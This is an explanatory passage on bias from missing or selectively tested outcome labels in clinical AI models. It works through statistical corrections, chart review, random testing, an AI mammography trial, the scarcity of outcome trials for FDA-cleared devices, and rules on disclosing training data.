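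The estimate becomes unstable when patients have only a small chance of being tested. Suppose doctors test 1% of 1,000 patients with vague symptoms. Each of the 10 tested patients represents 100 people, so the estimate is 100 cases if one tests positive and zero if none do. Chang and Wiens explain that the variance of such estimates can grow in proportion to 1/(η(1 − η)), where η is the smallest chance of a test. Lowering η from 10% to 1% multiplies this factor by about nine. Very small chances are common because doctors often order a test only when a patient's symptoms meet a threshold.

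The measured gains are modest. In the simulations by Chang and Wiens, related causal methods ranked patients about as well as an uncorrected model trained only on tested patients. In the ECG simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting didn't help until the weights included information that a real analyst wouldn't have.

### One round of expectation-maximisation

*Expectation-maximisation* is a general way to fit a model when some values are missing. The analyst fills the gaps with the model's current estimates, refits the model to the completed data, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Chang and Wiens adapted it to selective testing.

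Suppose 100 patients have identical model inputs. Doctors test 40 and find that 8 are ill, so a model trained on the tested patients starts with an estimate of 20%. In the *expectation step*, the 40 tested patients keep their results and each of the 60 untested patients gets a label of 0.2 instead of the zero that most developers would enter.

In the *maximisation step*, the analyst looks for the estimate p that minimises the total loss. Each patient contributes

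L(Q, p) + Q × L(ỹ, p × t),

where L is the log loss, Q is the label from the expectation step, ỹ is the recorded label (zero for anyone untested) and t is the estimated chance of a test, here 0.4. The first part pulls p towards the filled-in labels. For untested patients, the second part pulls p down, and pulls harder where testing is common. For patients with a positive test, it counts the result a second time. Over all 100 patients, the loss is

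−28 log p − 80 log(1 − p) − 12 log(1 − 0.4p),

apart from a constant, and it is smallest at p = 0.25. The estimate therefore rises from 20% to 25%. In the next round, the untested patients get a label of 0.25.

The table adds a second kind of patient, whose true risk is also 20%. Doctors test only 10 in 100 of these patients and find 2 ill.

| Estimated risk | 40% tested | 10% tested |
|---|---|---|
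| Untested counted as negative | 8% | 2% |
| Tested patients only | 20% | 20% |
| After one round | 25% | 21% |
| After the estimates settle | 30% | 29% |

The method nearly removes the fourfold gap that comes from counting untested patients as negative. But it raises both estimates to about 1.5 times the true risk, because positive results count twice. Chang and Wiens note that a heavier penalty for missed cases doesn't affect the AUROC, and they judge the method only on how well it ranks patients. A hospital that acts when a patient's risk exceeds a fixed threshold would have to recalibrate the estimates, which would require outcomes for some untested patients.

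In this example, the tested patients alone are enough to get the right answer. The method is meant for data with many features, where some combinations have hardly any tested patients. In the simulations described earlier, its median AUROC was slightly below that of the tested-only model (0.787 against 0.815), but its lowest was much higher (0.768 against 0.623).

Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had had a blood culture, so nearly all the sepsis labels were known. They hid labels according to invented testing policies and compared how well each method performed. Their own method reached a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the next best method and 0.633 for a model trained on every label. Even the model trained on every label was weak, so the test had little room to show a gain. Three of the eight alternatives had a smaller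 accuracy gap between Black and White patients than Chang and Wiens's method, although one of the three ranked patients worse than chance.

The method assumes that the recorded features and the patient's group account for who gets tested. Like weighting, it fails for patients doctors never test. For them t is zero, so the second part of the loss disappears and the model's first guess stays unchanged.

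### Using known disease rates

An analyst who knows how common a disease is can estimate how many cases are missing. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) applied this idea to breast cancer in 54,746 women under 45 from the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. The researchers set the overall cancer rate at 2%, based on national statistics.

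Among 10,000 such women, 5,100 have a mammogram and 153 of them have cancer. An overall rate of 2% means 200 cases, which leaves 47 among the 4,900 untested women, a risk of about 1%. This estimate depends heavily on the overall rate. At 2.5%, the risk in untested women doubles to about 2%, and at 1.5% no cases would be left among them.

The full model gives each woman a risk score based on seven recorded features and one unrecorded quantity, which stands for things like visible symptoms. Her chance of being tested rises with the score but may also depend on other factors. The model is constrained by the known disease rate and by an *expertise constraint*, which lets some features affect testing only through risk. A patient's height, for example, presumably affects whether a doctor orders a cancer test only through any effect it has on her risk. The expertise constraint doesn't apply to age,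 ethnicity, social position or genetic risk, which could plausibly affect testing for other reasons.

Without the disease rate, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. Britain invites women for screening from age 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at higher risk. Adding the disease rate corrected the trend. The researchers could also check the estimates for untested women, but only for those who came back for a later visit. Of those in the highest fifth of estimated risk, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The AUROC was 0.63, similar to established breast cancer models with comparable inputs.

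The method's main weakness is the choice of disease rate. National cancer statistics count diagnosed cancers, so they have some of the same gaps the method is meant to fill. Women who volunteer for research may also be healthier than the population the statistics cover, in which case the model would count their lower cancer rate as undetected cancer. Rates from autopsies, or from surveys that test every participant, would be safer, but few diseases have them for the right age group and region.

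### Reviewing a sample of charts

Reviewers who read full patient files can estimate the capture rate and the rate of false codes, the two numbers needed to correct recorded risks with the earlier equation. Few hospitals can afford to review every file, so the estimates depend on which files they choose.

Suppose 300 of 10,000 patients have the code for a disease, 700 have no code but take a related medicine, and 9,000 have neither. A random sample of 300 files would include only about 11 ill patients. If the reviewers instead read 100 files from each group, they might find 80, 20 and 0 ill patients. Scaled up to the full groups, this gives 240 cases with a code and 140 without, so the capture rate is 63%. But by the rule of three, finding nobody ill among 100 patients is compatible with a risk of up to 3%, or 270 more cases among the 9,000. The capture rate could then be as low as 37%, and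 the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the patients with neither the code nor the medicine.

Lotspeich, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Data Challenges to Measure Whole-Person Health in Electronic Health Records*, compared several ways of choosing which patients' files to review for a study of general health and hospital use. In their simulations, the most informative was *residual sampling*, which fits a model to the unchecked data and picks the patients whose outcomes fit it worst. The choice must use only information available for every patient, or the reviewed files won't support conclusions about the rest. Analysts also can't correct a residual sample by weighting, because patients who fit the model well have no chance of selection.

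Choosing files well doesn't help if the information was never in them. For *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025), four reviewers spent 100 hours over six months on the files of 100 patients in North Carolina. The extracted data lacked 413 of the 1,000 measurements the researchers wanted, such as cholesterol and blood sugar. The reviewers looked for related diagnoses to fill the gaps. A note of diabetes, for instance, would count as an unhealthy blood sugar level. They recovered 45 of the 413, or 11%.

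A program that searched the diagnosis codes for the same terms recovered 51 values, and it could cover all 1,000 patients with almost no extra work. When a language model suggested more search terms based on the clinicians' examples and clinicians removed the bad ones, the program recovered 45 values, the same number as the reviewers. Without those examples, the language model suggested 656 terms, which recovered only three values.

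This method recovers only unhealthy values, because doctors record diabetes but rarely record its absence. Filling gaps with only these values makes patients look sicker on average, so an analyst would still have to estimate the normal ones. Broad search terms also add mistakes. The term "infection" was meant to indicate severe inflammation, but it also matched ordinary colds.

### Asking patients, testing at random and linking registers

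Asking patients directly can recover symptoms that clinicians didn't write down. In the breast cancer trial analysed by Filis and colleagues, the midway questionnaire identified 145 women on the more intensive treatment whose pain was missing from the clinicians' records. A questionnaire can't establish that the drug caused the pain, and it works only for patients who answer. The sickest patients may be the least able to fill in a form, which would make a symptom look rarer than it is. If 200 of 1,000 patients have a symptom, and half of them reply compared with 80% of the others, the symptom appears in 13.5% of replies although 20% of patients have it.

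Doctors could also record more, for example by coding their reasons for not ordering a test or treatment. If a doctor decides against 40 tests or treatments a day and each reason takes 30 seconds to enter, she loses 20 minutes. A hospital might reasonably ask for this only where a model depends on those reasons.

For a disease that only a test can reveal, the most direct remedy is to test some patients at random. Suppose a hospital tests 500 patients chosen at random from 10,000 whom doctors would not have tested. If 10 have the disease, the estimated risk in the whole group is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%. Because the hospital set each patient's chance of being tested, it knows that chance, and doctors' unrecorded reasons don't bias the estimate. The hospital could also give patients with a higher estimated risk a greater chance of being tested, then weight the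 results to correct for this.

Patients can still refuse, and if those who refuse differ in risk, the bias returns. The tests also do some harm. With a specificity of 95%, testing the 500 would produce about 25 false alarms and at most 10 real cases, and some of those 25 patients would go on to riskier procedures. Random testing is therefore easier to justify for a blood test than for cardiac catheterization. For very rare diseases it is impractical because, by the rule of three, too many patients would have to be tested.

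Linking hospital files to registers of deaths or cancers takes none of patients' time and can recover what happened to them elsewhere. A register could show that the man with nausea in the earlier example died in another hospital. But a cancer register contains only cancers that somebody diagnosed, and a death certificate can give the wrong cause. Linking also requires names, dates of birth or identity numbers, which makes a leak more harmful. Links are most likely to fail for people who have moved or changed their names, so the remaining gaps may again be concentrated in certain groups.

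### A trial that could count its misses

Breast screening avoids much of the problem because the programme doesn't wait for a doctor to suspect cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

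The researchers then counted *interval cancers*, which screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

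The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. With about 53,000 women in each group, the published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, followed by about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The AI group therefore had some 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. AI may have found many of the extra cancers earlier than usual, which could help the women concerned. Others may never have caused trouble, in which case finding them would have led only to unnecessary treatment. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two.

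An interval cancer isn't always a mistake by the radiologist who read the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw possible signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

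The Swedish programme's false alarms, recalls and workload are also easier to count than those of ordinary testing. A specificity of 98.5% means that about 800 women in each group had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites an earlier analysis of 80,033 of the women, in which the programme recalled 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* adds that AI cut the reading workload by 44.3%. So screening with AI found more cancers with less work and about the same number of false alarms. These results apply to women who take part in screening, so they can't show how many cancers occur in women who stay away.

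### Trials with patient outcomes

Few AI products have had this kind of test. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Of those 34, twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy, which depends on someone's label being right.

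Of the devices, 1,059 were for radiology, and only 3 of these had trials. Of the 34 trials, 9 reported results for any subgroup of patients and 3 reported them by race or ethnicity, so most couldn't reveal the unequal errors described in the previous section.

The numbers are less certain than the title suggests. The researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance or were registered in other countries. On the other hand, they classified trials by their planned main outcome, whether or not results had appeared, and their table lists 4 of the 34 as retrospective. Even if they missed nine trials for every one they found, three quarters of the devices would still have no trial.

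One reason is that most devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Another reason is that trials that measure patient outcomes have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. Nearly three quarters of the 34 trials had 500 participants or fewer. A trial with 250 patients in each group would have the same chance only if deaths fell from 10% to below 4%.

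A trial can show that a model trained on faulty labels does more good than harm, or that an apparently accurate one doesn't help, but it doesn't repair the training data. It measures the combined effect of the model and the staff who use it, so the result may not carry over to a hospital where staff respond to the model differently.

### Models that decline to answer

Developers can also have a model *abstain*, or give no estimate, when a patient is too unlike those it was trained on. They measure how much each new patient differs from the training data and refer anyone beyond a set limit to a clinician.

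Suppose a model is right about 90% of 900 familiar patients and 50% of 100 unfamiliar ones, or 86% overall. If it abstains on the unfamiliar patients, its accuracy rises to 90%, but its predictions are no better and those patients still need a diagnosis. If 60 of the 100 belong to a minority that makes up 150 of the 1,000 patients, the model gives no estimate for 40% of the minority and about 5% of everyone else. Developers should therefore report which patients the model abstains on as well as its accuracy for the rest.

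Abstaining helps only when the patient's record is unusual compared with the model's training data. It might have helped the young woman whose lungs failed after she took an acne drug, but probably not the man with nausea, because his record looked like those of thousands of ordinary stomach complaints, some of which were also mislabelled. The model still needs to be tested at a point before clinicians recognise the problem, or against outcomes that don't depend on their suspecting it.

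### What developers must disclose about training data

A hospital can't judge which of these remedies a model needs without knowing what data the model was trained on. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health-record software, has required some of this information since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how the developer validated it and its known risks. In a letter about a plan to drop the requirement, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures, known as "model cards", to nutrition labels.

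ONC finalised a rule in October 2026 that removes the model card requirement. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that fewer requirements will give developers more time for what hospitals need and make it easier for new companies to compete. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports an expected saving of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, including the model cards. Although ONC removed only 14 of its 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 it first proposed, it did not keep the model cards.

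The loss is limited, because a statement that a model was trained on records from three hospitals doesn't show how many illnesses those hospitals failed to record. But a buyer could have used that statement to notice that none of the three resembled her own. After the change, she can still ask for the same information in a contract, though this is easier for a large health system than for a small clinic.

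The FDA's public information on cleared AI devices is too incomplete to fill in what was not recorded. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. The FDA's information included sample size for 46.7% of them and patients' demographic characteristics for 4.5%.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further, but its documentation rules don't yet apply to medical devices. Under these rules, developers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, must document where their training data came from, how they selected and labelled them, and what gaps and biases they found. Most of this documentation goes to regulators and assessors, though hospitals must receive relevant details in the instructions for use. The rules were originally due to cover medical devices from August 2027, and in November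 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Developers of general-purpose language models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, with a later deadline for models already on the market. The summary describes broad types of sources and doesn't have to state how many negative trials or unsuccessful cases they contain.
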